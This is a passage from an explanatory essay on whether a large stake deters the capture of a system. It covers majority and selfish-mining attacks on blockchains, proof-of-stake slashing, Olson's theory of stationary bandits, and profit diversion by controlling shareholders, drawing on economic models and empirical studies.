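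Waiting for a vote is also risky for the holder. Lenders and exchanges require a short seller to keep enough collateral to cover losses so far, and they demand more when the price rises (a *margin call*). Suppose the price rises by 40% during the wait. The short position has lost $12 million. The holder's own coins have gained $8 million, but if they are locked up for the vote, the holder can't sell them to raise cash. If the exchange closes the short position, the holder has a realized loss and an unhedged stake, and no longer has a reason to attack.

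Wang, Wu and Neumueller (2026), in *LASB*, studied these obstacles for an attacker who wants to take over Bitcoin, wreck confidence in it and profit from a short position. They object to earlier models in which an attacker can short any amount without disturbing the market. In their model, *market makers*, the firms that continually offer to buy and sell, watch for unusual trading and withdraw when they become suspicious. In simulations based on past market crises, they took about 80 minutes to withdraw. An attacker who trades slowly to avoid notice has to stay hidden for longer.

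An attacker may be unable to collect on a winning bet. An exchange pays winners with the losers' collateral and an insurance fund, and a crash big enough to make the attacker rich can empty both. Eisenberg got around this problem by borrowing against his winnings while the other customers' money was still on the exchange. He could never have collected them from the losing side of his contract, which was his own nearly empty account.

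The exchanges best able to pay also check their customers' identities, so using one ties the attacker's name to the position and raises F. Smaller markets offer more anonymity but much less money.

Wang and colleagues combined these limits and estimated that, under market conditions on 8 January 2026, an attack on Bitcoin would have cost $24.1 billion in machines and energy, and the attacker could have extracted about $1 billion. By that estimate, the attacker would have lost almost 96% of the investment.

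Farokhnia and Goharshady, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2025), reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that such an attack is "possible and profitable" because the annual trade in Bitcoin derivatives is more than a thousand times larger than the necessary investment in hardware. But annual trade counts the same money every time it changes hands. An attacker needs to know how large a position they can build and cash out within a short period. Wang and colleagues are more convincing here because they try to estimate that.

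Wang and colleagues' result is about an outsider who has to buy everything. A participant who already has the machines doesn't have to spend the $24.1 billion again, although the machines may lose much of their value if Bitcoin collapses. The result applies even less well to a DAO. Votes in a small DAO can cost a few thousand dollars, so the attacker has little to recover, but the market for shorting its token may be tiny or may not exist. Wang and colleagues also leave out attackers who don't care about profit, such as governments, which don't need a short position and so don't face these trading limits.

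### Has anyone done this before a DAO vote?

No well-documented governance attack seems to involve a large holder who first shorted the token. Feichtinger and colleagues mention hedging only as something an attacker could do.

Eisenberg had a short position in MNGO, but he made his money by manipulating the price feed and later voted to keep what he had already taken, so the Mango Markets exploit isn't an example of someone capturing a system to profit from a short. BonkDAO's attacker comes a little closer, because they borrowed some BONK and started selling before the DAO announced the theft. But by then they also held nearly the whole treasury in BONK, so a fall in the price still hurt them.

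Most known attackers had little reason to hedge, because their stakes were small compared with what they took. Hedging makes sense for someone who already owned a large stake before thinking of an attack, and few known attackers did.

A short position would also be hard to spot. A blockchain shows who bought tokens and how they voted, but a short position on a centralised exchange appears only in the exchange's private records. If a large holder shorted the token there and then voted for a ruinous proposal, the vote would look to other members like an expensive mistake.

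## Majority attacks on blockchains

Economists have studied the deterrence argument most closely in the case Nakamoto first applied it to, a miner with most of a blockchain's computing power. Such a miner may own none of the currency, so any stake that deters it must be its machines or the income it expects from mining.

### How a majority miner spends the same money twice

Suppose a miner with a majority wants to cheat an exchange out of $10 million. Budish describes the steps:

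1. The miner sends bitcoin worth $10 million to the exchange, and honest miners add the payment to the blockchain.
2. The miner secretly builds a second version of the blockchain, starting from the block before the payment. In this version the same bitcoin go to another account that the miner controls.
3. The exchange waits for more blocks, typically six (about an hour), and then pays out $10 million.
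4. The miner keeps building until the secret version is longer than the public one, and then publishes it.
5. The other miners follow the rule that the longest version is the true one. The payment to the exchange disappears from the record, so the miner has both the dollars and the bitcoin.

If the secret version is still behind when the exchange pays out, the miner can keep extending it, because a majority adds blocks faster on average and will eventually get ahead. Marginal Revolution's *Bitcoin is Less Secure than Most People Think* (2019) calls this an "n-spend" attack, because the attacker can spend the money more than twice.

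An attack with a bare majority is slow, though. Suppose the attacker makes payments for an hour and then has to wait another hour. By Budish's figures, the attack would take more than nine hours on average with 51% of the computing power, but only a little over two hours with 60%.

### Why mining income is a weak deterrent

Budish's argument has three steps. Suppose N identical machines are mining, and each costs c to run for the ten minutes it takes to add a block. This cost includes electricity and the cost of the money tied up in the machine. Whoever adds the block receives a reward, p. If the reward is larger than the total cost, more people start mining, and if it is smaller, some stop. The two should therefore end up equal:

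Nc = p

An outsider who wants a majority has to run more machines than all the honest miners together. If the attacker runs A times as many, for the time it normally takes to add t blocks, the attack costs ANct. It is unprofitable only if this cost is larger than the take, G:

ANct > G

Because Nc equals p, this is the same as

p > G/(At)

The attacker collects G once, but the blockchain has to pay p for every block, whether or not anyone is planning an attack.

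In Budish's main example, with one hour of payments and one hour of waiting, the cheapest attack uses 1.43 times as many machines as the honest miners have and lasts about 14 blocks. The product of those two numbers is about 20, so the reward for each block must be at least one-twentieth, or 5%, of the amount stolen to deter the attack. To deter a theft of $1 billion, a blockchain would have to pay its miners $50 million every ten minutes, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Bitcoin's reward has averaged about $250,000 a block in recent years, which by this calculation would deter only thefts of up to $5 million.

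Longer waits make deterrence cheaper. If an attack had to last a week, deterring the same $1 billion theft would cost about $48 billion a year. But few people would want to wait a week for a payment.

Budish's inequality includes the direct cost of an attack, ANct, which corresponds to C in the condition for capture to be profitable, but it has no term for the attacker's stake. Nakamoto expected a miner with a majority to prefer earning new coins honestly, but in Budish's model those coins only cover the cost of mining, so a miner gives up no profit by cheating. Klein and Leffler's competitive firms cheat their customers for the same reason. A real miner with unusually cheap electricity does make a profit, which it could lose by cheating.

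Budish compares this with the way a bank protects itself. A bank needs only a few guards because it can also call the police, and a robber who gets away may still go to prison. The same police and courts protect thousands of other buildings. A blockchain without help from the law has to maintain enough protection of its own to defeat the largest attack anyone might attempt.

### An attack that pays for itself

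The attack may cost even less than ANct. Once the secret version becomes the official one, the attacker receives the rewards for all the blocks in it. Budish shows that these rewards exactly cover the cost of the attack under three conditions: the attacker's machines are as cheap to run as everyone else's, the mining puzzle does not get harder during the attack, and the currency's price does not fall. C is then zero, and even a tiny theft is profitable. Budish considers these conditions unrealistic, but the result shows how much of the deterrent depends on the price falling.

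Gans and Halaburda (2023) argue in *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* that the cost of a majority attack can even be negative, because of the fees users pay to have their transactions recorded.

Suppose 100 machines are mining and one miner owns 40 of them. The miner moves all 40 to a secret version of the blockchain, leaving 60 on the public one, and adds 21 more to get ahead. The secret version has 61 machines instead of 100, so it gains a block about every 16 minutes instead of every ten. More transactions arrive between blocks, so the miner can fill each block with the ones that pay the highest fees. Each block therefore brings in more money for the same amount of computing. The owners of the other 60 machines earn nothing, because their blocks drop out of the record.

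If the extra fees are worth more than any additional cost of the 21 machines, the attack is profitable even though the miner steals nothing from users. Gans and Halaburda show that this is possible for a miner who starts with less than half of the computing power. The attack works only if there are more transactions than the blocks can hold, since users otherwise have little reason to pay a fee. It also doesn't work for a complete outsider, who would have to add more than 100 machines. The outsider's blocks would come faster than usual, so each would collect less in fees.

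Gans and Halaburda add that a miner could attack in short bursts, which others might not notice. An unnoticed attack would not lower the price, so even a miner who owned a lot of the currency would not lose money on it.

### When the machines are the stake

Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else, so their equipment would lose most of its value if Bitcoin collapsed. Budish estimates that all the machines mining Bitcoin were worth about $12.5 billion. If an attack made the currency worthless, an outsider who had bought that many machines would lose the full $12.5 billion, 2,500 times the $5 million it would cost to run the machines for the attack.

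Even a partial fall in the coin's price can cause a large loss. Budish assumes that 60% of mining income pays for running costs such as electricity and the other 40% pays for the machines. If the price permanently falls by 20%, a miner who used to earn $100 earns $80. Running costs are still $60, so only $20 is left for the machines instead of $40, and they lose half their value. A 40% fall would make the machines worthless.

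On these assumptions, a miner who owned half of Bitcoin's machines would lose about $1.6 billion if an attack lowered the price by only 10%. So the deterrence argument can work here even if premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, is mostly false.

However, the risk that mining machines will lose value deters only attackers who own the machines and cannot use them elsewhere. An attacker who rents them leaves the loss to their owners, much as someone who rents votes leaves the loss to the token holders. In 2020, miners could use the same machines for Ethereum and for Ethereum Classic, a much smaller blockchain that had split off from it. A miner could therefore attack Ethereum Classic and then go back to mining Ethereum with equipment as valuable as before.

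Budish calls relying on a collapse "hardly reassuring". Everyone who owns the currency would lose money along with the attacker, and a short seller might cause a collapse on purpose. In April 2024 there were about $24 billion in open Bitcoin futures on the major crypto exchanges, almost twice the value of the machines. An attacker could have held only part of this, because large short positions are hard to build.

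Users could also make the attacker's machines worthless on purpose. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* describes this "nuclear option", in which the community responds to an attack by switching to a mining puzzle that existing chips cannot solve. The switch would make every honest miner's chips worthless too. The threat works only once, because until someone designs chips for the new puzzle, miners have to use ordinary computers, which an attacker can sell afterwards.

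An attacker also has less reason to attack if it expects the victim to retaliate. Moroz, Aronoff and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Spend Counterattacks*, consider an exchange that gathers its own majority of the computing power and extends the original version of the blockchain until it is the longest again, which restores the stolen payment. Budish objects that every large business that accepts the currency would have to be ready to launch a majority attack at a moment's notice.

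### Attackers who want the currency to fail

A Goldfinger attacker, who gains from the currency's destruction, is harder to deter. Kroll and colleagues model the problem as a game between Auric, who wants to destroy a currency, and Bond, who represents its users. Bond first decides how much to pay the miners, and Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more than that.

Suppose the currency is worth $10 billion to its users and Auric would gain $3 billion from destroying it. Bond can save it by paying miners $3 billion. Kroll and colleagues compare this payment to a tax, because the computing it buys has no other use. If Auric would gain $12 billion, saving the currency would cost more than it is worth, so the currency would collapse.

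If Auric owned $1 billion worth of the currency, the net gain from destroying it would fall from $3 billion to $2 billion, and Bond could spend less on defence. But Auric would still attack if Bond spent less than $2 billion. Premise 5, that the holder decides based on the value of the stake, is therefore false here.

Bond is worse off without knowing how much Auric would gain. If the gain is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $20 billion, Bond does best by spending $5 billion, which gives the currency only a 25% chance of surviving. Kroll and colleagues point out that Auric might not need to attack, because a believable threat could scare users away. That would lower the price, reduce mining and make the currency easier to attack.

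The game has only one round, but a hostile government could remain a threat for years. The users would then have to keep paying for their defence, as they do in Budish's model.

### What has happened to prices

When Budish was writing in July 2024, nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum. The deterrence argument predicts this, but the absence of attacks doesn't show that the miners' stake was the reason. An attacker would also have had to obtain an enormous number of machines, and might have feared prosecution or a change to the mining puzzle.

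In June 2014, GHash.io, a *mining pool* whose members combined their computing power and shared the rewards, briefly accounted for about half of the Bitcoin network's total. After an outcry, it promised to stay below 40%. GHash.io had a business to protect, and it appears to have passed up a chance to attack. But a pool mostly directs machines that belong to its members, who can switch to another pool within minutes. GHash.io would have had to worry about losing its majority as soon as its members noticed an attack, even if the price of Bitcoin had not moved.

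Smaller blockchains have done worse. Budish lists eight majority attacks on currencies that split off from Bitcoin or Ethereum, with the total value of each currency's coins on the day before the attack. Comparing these values gives a rough idea of d, the fraction by which the price fell.

| Currency | Attack | Amount stolen | Value of all coins the day before | Change by the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
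| Bitcoin Gold | May 2018 | $18.6 million | $1.0 billion | Down 81% in 20 months |
| Bitcoin Gold | January 2020 | $72,000 | $190 million | – |
| Ethereum Classic | January 2019 | $1.1 million | $560 million | Up 54% in 19 months |
| Ethereum Classic | 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | $860 million | Down 2% in 5 days |
| Ethereum Classic | 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | $840 million | Down 10% in 23 days |
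| Ethereum Classic | 29 August 2020 | Unknown | $760 million | – |
| Bitcoin SV | June 2021 | Unknown | $2.4 billion | Up 13% in 6 weeks |
| Bitcoin SV | August 2021 | Unknown | $2.7 billion | – |

The changes over 19 or 20 months are poor evidence of the attacks' effects, because too much else happened in that time. Many smaller currencies lost most of their value in the same period as Bitcoin Gold. The shorter gaps are better evidence, and they show no collapse in value. Ethereum Classic lost about 12% of its value over four weeks that included two attacks, and Bitcoin SV rose. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* also describes the evidence that double-spending crashes a currency's price as weak.

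Even a 12% fall would have deterred someone who owned enough of the currency. The total value of Ethereum Classic fell by about $100 million that August, while the first two attacks took $7.3 million. If the attacks caused the whole fall, an attacker who owned more than about 7% of the coins would have lost more than they stole. Large owners therefore had a good reason not to attack. But the attackers needed only computing power, so premise 1, that whoever can capture the system holds a large stake in it, could fail completely.

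Theft may not have been the only motive. Budish notes that the crypto press speculated about sabotage after each of these attacks, although the reports gave few details.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project with its own token, announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed for private payments. Qubic said it sold the Monero it mined and used the money to pay bonuses to its miners and to buy and destroy some of its own tokens. It therefore had reason to want publicity and little reason to care about Monero's long-term price.

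Lee and Kim (2025) found in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* that Qubic never had a lasting majority. They matched blocks to Qubic using records from the Monero network, data that volunteers collected, and keys that Qubic later published. Qubic's share of the blocks averaged 23%. It approached or passed 50% for a few short periods, but never for a whole day.

Qubic did use a tactic called *selfish mining*, which doesn't need a majority. A selfish miner keeps new blocks secret and publishes them when other miners are about to catch up, so that the others' blocks drop out of the record and their work is wasted. In theory, a large enough miner can earn more than its fair share this way.

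Qubic earned less by mining selfishly than it should have earned by mining honestly. Lee and Kim count 11,045 successful blocks during the periods of selfish mining and the gaps that followed, 4% fewer than honest mining with the same computing power should have produced. When Qubic published a block at the same time as a competitor, its block usually reached other miners later, so they rarely built on it. Early on, Qubic's machines sometimes competed with each other for the same place in the blockchain. Volunteers also intercepted some of Qubic's secret blocks and tried to publish them early.

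Monero's price fell to about 20% below its starting level between 1 August and 17 October, but ended the period only 1% down. Qubic's token ended 43% down. Lee and Kim caution that one cannot tell from prices alone whether Qubic benefited from the attention. The fall in its token may also have had other causes.

Qubic kept up its campaign for weeks even though it earned less than honest mining would have, which is good evidence against assuming that miners simply maximise their mining rewards. The campaign is only weak evidence about how a real majority would affect a coin's price.

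### Destroying the attacker's deposit

Proof of stake can punish an attacker without waiting for the coin's price to fall. Ethereum's validators sign the blocks they accept, and a block becomes final when validators with two-thirds of all deposited coins have signed it.

To spend the same money twice, an attacker needs two conflicting blocks to become final. Each block needs signatures from validators holding two-thirds of the deposits, so validators holding at least one-third must have signed both. Honest validators never do this, and the signatures prove who did. The protocol then automatically destroys the guilty validators' deposits, which is called *slashing*. The attackers lose at least a third of all the deposited coins, even if the price doesn't move, while honest validators keep theirs. In the condition for capture to pay, slashing adds to the penalty, F, and does not depend on premise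 4.

Slashing also makes bribery more expensive, because a validator who takes a bribe risks their own deposit and the bribe has to cover that risk. If a collapse in price is the only punishment, a small bribe may be enough to win validators over, as it can be with token holders who rent out their votes.

Budish wrote *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* with the computer scientists Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden to find out when a blockchain can punish attackers in this way. The other participants must get proof of who is guilty before the attackers withdraw their money, and they must be able to agree on the punishment.

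Bitcoin cannot reliably punish an attacker with half or more of the resources while sparing everyone else. Its miners may stop and start whenever they like, and the paper proves that no system that allows this can do so. Suppose half of the miners go silent for a day and then publish their own history of that day. Someone who joins later sees two histories with equal support and cannot tell which half went silent, so any rule meant to punish the dishonest half could punish the honest half instead.

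Unreliable communication can also defeat slashing. Suppose an attacker has a third of the deposits, and the honest validators are split into two equal groups that cannot reach each other. The attacker signs one block with the first group and a conflicting block with the second, so each block has signatures from the two-thirds of deposits it needs. If there is no limit on how long messages can take, the attacker can withdraw its deposit before the two groups discover the conflict.

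The paper's positive result requires honest validators to stay online, messages to arrive within a known time, and the attacker to have less than two-thirds of the deposits. An attacker with 60%, for example, loses at least 33 percentage points through slashing and has at most 27% left. The honest validators still have 40%, so they hold a majority of the remaining deposits and can agree to carry out the punishment.

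Validators also have to wait to withdraw their stake, so that an attacker cannot leave before the others discover the attack. This delay doesn't stop an attacker from hedging elsewhere, and neither do the locks that some DAOs put on voters' tokens.

Slashing does much less to deter someone who only wants to stop the system. Validators with more than a third of the deposits can prevent any block from becoming final by not signing, and this doesn't prove an attack, since their computers may have failed. Ethereum therefore takes coins from silent validators only slowly. Budish calculates that halting Ethereum would cost an attacker an amount equal to 0.09% of the honest validators' total deposits for a day, or 4.7% for a week.

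Designers can protect against thieves with larger stakes by requiring more signatures, but this makes sabotage easier. If a block needed signatures from the holders of 90% of the deposits, slashing could work against attackers with up to 90%, but anyone with slightly more than 10% could halt the blockchain.

Under Ethereum's rules, slashing, the automatic destruction of a cheater's deposits, stops being reliable once an attacker holds two-thirds of all deposits. Such an attacker can finalise blocks alone, and can withdraw its deposits before any block that would destroy them becomes final. The penalty therefore cannot reach a participant with a stake this large. Ethereum's documentation, as Budish quotes it, lists two remaining defences: the enormous cost of buying that many coins, and the possibility that users will agree to abandon the attacker's version of the blockchain and continue with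 another.

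## Rulers and controlling shareholders who take without destroying

A participant too powerful for anyone to punish can keep the system running and take part of what everyone else earns, year after year. In that case, Premise 4, that capture destroys the stake's value, is false. Rulers have done this for most of recorded history, and economists have a theory of how much they take.

### Roving and stationary bandits

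In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxed people heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson (1993, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*) because Feng stole from them continually, while the bandits soon moved on.

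Olson argues that a *roving bandit* has no reason to leave anything behind, so people who expect one have little reason to produce anything. A *stationary bandit* controls a territory and plans to collect again next year. He gets more in the long run by taking only a share, because people who can keep the rest will go on working and investing. He also gains by keeping other thieves out and by paying for anything else that raises his tax revenue by at least what it costs. If he collects a third of any extra income, he will spend another dollar on public order as long as it raises the country's income by at least three dollars.

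Olson calls this an *encompassing interest*. The larger a ruler's share of a society's income, the more the ruler gains when the society does well. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. He gives stationary bandits much credit because civilisation advanced considerably from the first empires until about the French Revolution, while most people lived under autocrats.

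The idea that a large stake restrains its owner is therefore partly right. A villager in southern Italy told a researcher that monarchy was the best government because the king owned the country and would fix it, as a homeowner fixes bad wiring. Olson agreed that a king has this reason to maintain his country. But he pointed out that an absolute ruler is more like the owner of everything in the country, including people's labour, and so has a reason to charge as much as possible for all of it. By his account, the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all the tax they could.

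### How much a ruler takes

A ruler can choose how much to take, and therefore how much damage to do. The general condition under which capture pays leaves out this choice, because it treats capture as a single act that does a fixed amount of damage.

Suppose a country would produce an income of 100 without taxes, and each percentage point of tax lowers that by one, because people work and invest less. At tax rate t, income is 100(1 − t). The ruler keeps the tax and also owns a share f of the country's farms and businesses, which brings in the same share of income after tax. The ruler's total is

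100(1 − t)[t + f(1 − t)]

and the tax rate that makes this as large as possible is

t = (1 − 2f)/(2(1 − f))

| Ruler's share of private income | Best tax rate for the ruler | Country's income | Ruler's total | Everyone else's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 25% | 33% | 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A ruler who owns nothing does best with a tax rate of 50%, because above that rate the fall in income reduces revenue by more than the higher rate adds. A ruler who receives a quarter of private income also loses earnings from farms and businesses when income falls, so the best rate is lower, at 33%. A ruler who receives half or more does best with no tax.

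McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved a more general version of the last result. A majority that earns a large enough share of the country's market income has what they call a "super-encompassing" interest, and it redistributes nothing to itself. In a later version of the model, McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, also finds a threshold above which the rulers tax only to pay for public goods. This is about the strongest case for relying on a large stake, because self-interest alone keeps the rulers from taking other people's money, even when they earn only part of the country's income.

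But the result depends on how much income the tax destroys. In the example, the first dollar of tax destroys about a dollar of income. Suppose instead that each percentage point of tax lowers income, which starts at 100, by only a quarter of a point. The ruler who owns half of private income, and who taxed nothing before, now does best with a tax rate of 100%. The country's income falls to 75, but the ruler gets all of it, compared with 50 when there was no tax. A ruler would have to own at least 80% of private income to gain nothing by taxing the rest.

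People would not go on producing three-quarters of the usual amount for long if they could keep none of it. But they cannot undo work they have already done, so the example better describes a ruler seizing savings, or a voter emptying a treasury, than a permanent tax.

If taking did no damage at all, income would stay at 100 and the ruler would get

100[f + (1 − f)t]

This rises with t whenever f is less than 1, so the ruler would take everything. Even a ruler who owned 99% of private income would take the last 1%, since each dollar of tax costs that ruler 99 cents in private income and brings in a dollar. A stake gives its owner a reason not to destroy things, but it deters the owner from taking other people's property only if doing so would do enough damage to the owner's own.

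Olson applied the same reasoning to groups with influence but little ownership. A lobby whose members earn 1% of a country's income bears only 1% of the damage it does, so it has no reason to stop until the last dollar it takes costs the country $100. A majority that earns three-fifths of the country's income and takes another fifth of it from everyone else would stop sooner, when the last dollar it takes costs the country $1.25.

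### Rulers who expect to lose power

Rulers have a financial reason to protect their subjects' wealth only if they expect to stay in power. Olson pointed out that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in during the rest of the reign.

Suppose a mill worth $1 million yields $100,000 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to stay in power for twenty years will collect $2 million by leaving the mill with its owner. A ruler who expects to last three years will collect only $300,000, and does better by seizing the mill. The country and the mill may both survive, but the ruler will no longer be in power to tax them. In the condition for repeated dealings, such a ruler has a low discount factor, so even a large future income does little to deter seizure.

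The ruler can promise not to seize anything, but an absolute ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce the promise. People who doubt the promise will invest less. That reduces the tax the ruler can expect from them, which makes breaking the promise more attractive.

As evidence, Olson wrote that monarchs and dictators had confiscated property, repudiated loans and debased their coins so often that the cases were "almost beyond counting". He knew of no long line of absolute rulers who had respected property without interruption, and he thought rapid growth under a strong dictator lasted for one or two rulers at most. He also suggested that subjects had good reason to mean "long live the king", and that hereditary monarchy made kings care more about the distant future.

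These examples fit the theory, but Olson did not compare secure rulers with insecure ones. A king who is sure of the throne may also debase the coinage to pay for a war. Rulers who fear losing power plausibly plunder faster, but the examples don't show how much faster or how often fear was the reason.

Some rulers with a secure hold on power have also done enormous damage. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson's ruler is too much like a profit-maximising business, and gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson recognised that autocrats want armies, prestige and more territory, and that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large part of the country's output. But in his theory they first collect as much as they can and then spend it on these things, so they still want a productive country. A ruler who lets millions of taxpayers starve for an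 ideology doesn't fit that account, and premise 5, that the holder decides by the value of the stake, is false in that case.

### Diverting a company's profits

A controlling shareholder is in a similar position to a ruler, except that courts have power over the shareholder. *Private benefits of control* are gains that go to whoever controls an organisation and that the other owners don't share. A controlling shareholder can get them by drawing a large salary, borrowing from the company at low interest, or having it sell its products cheaply to another firm the shareholder owns. Economists call this *tunnelling*. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues note in *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (2002) that much of it is legal in most countries, as long as it stops short of theft.

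Their model has a single shareholder who fully controls a company and owns a share a of it. Before paying dividends, this owner diverts a fraction s of the profits. Diverting money has costs, such as setting up intermediary companies and taking legal risks, and each extra dollar is more expensive to divert than the last. As with a treasury that token holders share, part of each dollar already belongs to the owner, so the gain is only 1 − a. The owner therefore keeps going until

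marginal cost of diverting = 1 − a

An owner with 20% of the shares stops diverting money when taking another dollar would waste 80 cents of it, while an owner with 60% stops when it would waste 40 cents.

How much money this comes to depends on the costs. In one version of the model, diverting a fraction s of the profits wastes ½ks² of them, where k is higher if the law protects other shareholders better. The owner then diverts

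s = (1 − a)/k

Suppose the company makes $100 million and k is 2.

| Owner's share | Amount diverted | Part of it wasted | Owner's total | Other shareholders' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $16 million | $36 million instead of $20 million | $48 million instead of $80 million |
| 60% | $20 million | $4 million | $64 million instead of $60 million | $32 million instead of $40 million |

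Tripling the stake halves the diversion, but the majority owner still diverts a fifth of the profits. Better law would have the same effect, since the owner with 20% would also divert only $20 million if k were 4. If k were close to zero, diversion would cost almost nothing and both owners would take everything, like the ruler whose taxes do no damage.

In this model, the company earns $100 million no matter how much the owner diverts, so premise 4 is false by assumption. The cost of getting the money out limits how much the owner takes, and it belongs with the direct cost, C, and the expected penalty, F, in the general condition. The stake still discourages some diversion, because an owner who already receives 60% of each dollar will go to less trouble to get the rest.

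The model also shows why a fall in share price may not hurt the person who causes it. When the owner has 20% of the shares, the other shareholders' dividends fall by 40%, and the price of their shares should fall with them, but the owner is $16 million better off. To the other shareholders, the fall in price looks like the damage that is supposed to deter the owner, although half of what they lost went to the owner.

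Something like this may have happened in Russia in the late 1990s. The firm Menatep, which controlled the oil company Yukos, was accused of stripping profits from Yukos's subsidiaries. Menatep then bought another oil company, Eastern Oil. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) reports that investors feared the same treatment, and the share price of Eastern's subsidiary Tomskneft fell sharply. The accusations don't prove that Menatep stripped profits from Yukos's subsidiaries. But Tomskneft still had its oil, so investors seem to have expected Menatep to keep more of the money from it.

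### Keeping control while the stake shrinks

Bebchuk and colleagues describe three ways a shareholder can keep control of a company with only a small stake. The simplest is *dual-class shares*, where the controller's shares have more votes than the ones the public buys. Another is for the controller's companies to own shares in each other, which helps keep the controller in charge.

The third and most common way is a *pyramid*. Suppose a family owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of company B, which owns 50% of company C. The family controls all three, but its stake in C is only 12.5%. If C loses a dollar, the family loses 12.5 cents. Each further level halves the stake, and the family remains in control.

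Sweden's Wallenberg family combined these methods. Its companies accounted for about 40% of the shares listed on the Stockholm Stock Exchange. According to 1990 figures, family trusts held about 20% of the equity and 40% of the votes in Investor, the group's main holding company. Investor held less than 7% of the equity in the appliance maker Electrolux, but about 95% of the votes. Through Investor, the trusts therefore owned less than 1.5% of Electrolux's equity.

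A shareholder who hedges also ends up with votes and little risk, but a hedge may expire, while a pyramid can last for generations.

As the stake shrinks, the damage a controller is willing to do grows quickly. Suppose a company must choose between two projects. The first is worth $100 million in total and gives the controller $3 million more in private benefits than the second. Bebchuk and colleagues show that the controller will prefer the first project unless the second is worth more by at least

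((1 − a)/a) × $3 million

A controller with half the shares gives up the private benefits only if the second project is worth more than $103 million. With a tenth of the shares, the threshold is $127 million. That controller would turn down a second project worth $126 million, destroying $26 million of value to keep $3 million in private benefits. Taking here reduces the value of the controller's stake, but other shareholders bear most of the loss.

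The law might also restrain such a controller, as might the need to sell more shares in future, because investors will pay less if the controller has a reputation for cheating them. Bebchuk and colleagues cite a study of South Africa in which controlling shareholders with better reputations tended to have smaller stakes. Their reputations seem to have partly replaced large stakes as a reason for investors to trust them. If investors trusted only people with a lot to lose in the company, one would expect the shareholders with better reputations to have larger stakes.

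Bebchuk and colleagues also suggest that families may limit what they take so that the business can keep growing for their children, which is similar to Olson's argument for hereditary kings.

### Ownership and company value

Outsiders rarely see how much a controlling shareholder diverts, so researchers look at *Tobin's q*, the market value of a company divided by the cost of replacing its assets. If investors expect the controller to take a lot, they should pay less for the shares, lowering q. Many other things also affect q, such as patents and growth prospects, so it is a rough measure of diversion.

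La Porta and colleagues tested their model on 539 large companies in 27 wealthy countries, mostly with data from 1995 and 1996. Each company had a shareholder with more than 10% of the votes. On average, these shareholders had 39% of the votes and a right to 29% of the profits.

Companies were worth more when the controlling shareholder had a larger share of the profits, as the deterrence argument predicts, but the effect was small. In civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, raising that share from 20% to 30% went with a rise in q of about 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the measure of legal protection. The typical q in these countries was about 1.2. In common-law countries such as Britain, where the law generally protects small shareholders better, the rise was about 0.02 to 0.03.

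The legal system mattered more than the size of the controlling shareholder's stake. Companies in common-law countries had a Tobin's q about 0.28 higher than similar companies in civil-law countries. In the same calculation, raising the controlling shareholder's stake from 20% to 60% in a civil-law country would add only about 0.10.

The effect of a larger stake may be bigger than this. La Porta and colleagues treated anyone with more than 10% of the votes as fully in control. If shareholders with more votes have more power to take, the harm from that extra power would hide some of the benefit of a larger stake. La Porta and colleagues summarise a study by Claessens and others (2002) that separated the two effects in several East Asian countries. It found that companies were worth more when the controller had a larger share of the profits, and less when the controller had more control.

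European companies show a similar pattern. *Separating the Impact of Dual Class Shares, Pyramids and Cross-ownership* (Bennedsen and Nielsen, 2004) covers more than 4,000 companies in 14 Western European countries. Companies were worth less when the controller's share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits. The loss of value was larger with dual-class shares than with pyramids, and larger where the law protected investors less.

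The price of votes is another clue to the size of private benefits. When a company has two classes of shares with the same dividends, the class with more votes often costs more. La Porta and colleagues report that earlier studies tended to find a larger price gap in countries with weaker protection for shareholders, as would be expected if control is worth more where the controller can take more.

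In *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988) compared 371 of the 500 largest US industrial companies in 1980. They found that companies whose managers held a larger stake did not always have a higher value, as measured by Tobin's q.

| Shares owned by the board of directors | Change in q for each extra percentage point |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | Up 0.062 |
| 5% to 25% | Down 0.016 |
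| Over 25% | Up 0.008 |

A company whose board owned 25% was therefore worth about as much, relative to its assets, as one whose board owned almost nothing. Morck and colleagues suggest that directors with more shares care more about the company's value but are also harder to remove. An earlier study found no hostile takeovers of companies whose insiders owned more than 30%. Once directors are safe from removal, owning more shares adds little to their power, so the company's value relative to its assets may rise again.

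Olson's rulers take more when they feel insecure, but these directors seem to take more when they feel safe. An absolute ruler can already take anything, so security only gives the ruler a longer future to protect. A director of a large company can take much less at first, and each additional share brings both more reason to protect the company and more power to exploit it. A buyer of voting tokens is more like the director until the buyer holds enough tokens to have control.

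Only 52 of the American companies had boards that owned more than 25%, so the last row of the table relies on few cases. Morck and colleagues also chose 5% and 25% as the dividing points mostly because those points fitted the data best. *Insider ownership and firm value*, which repeated their study and three other influential ones, found that the shape of the relationship between ownership and value differs between groups of companies, though Fabisik, Fahlenbrach and colleagues still describe the rise and later fall in value as a well-known result.

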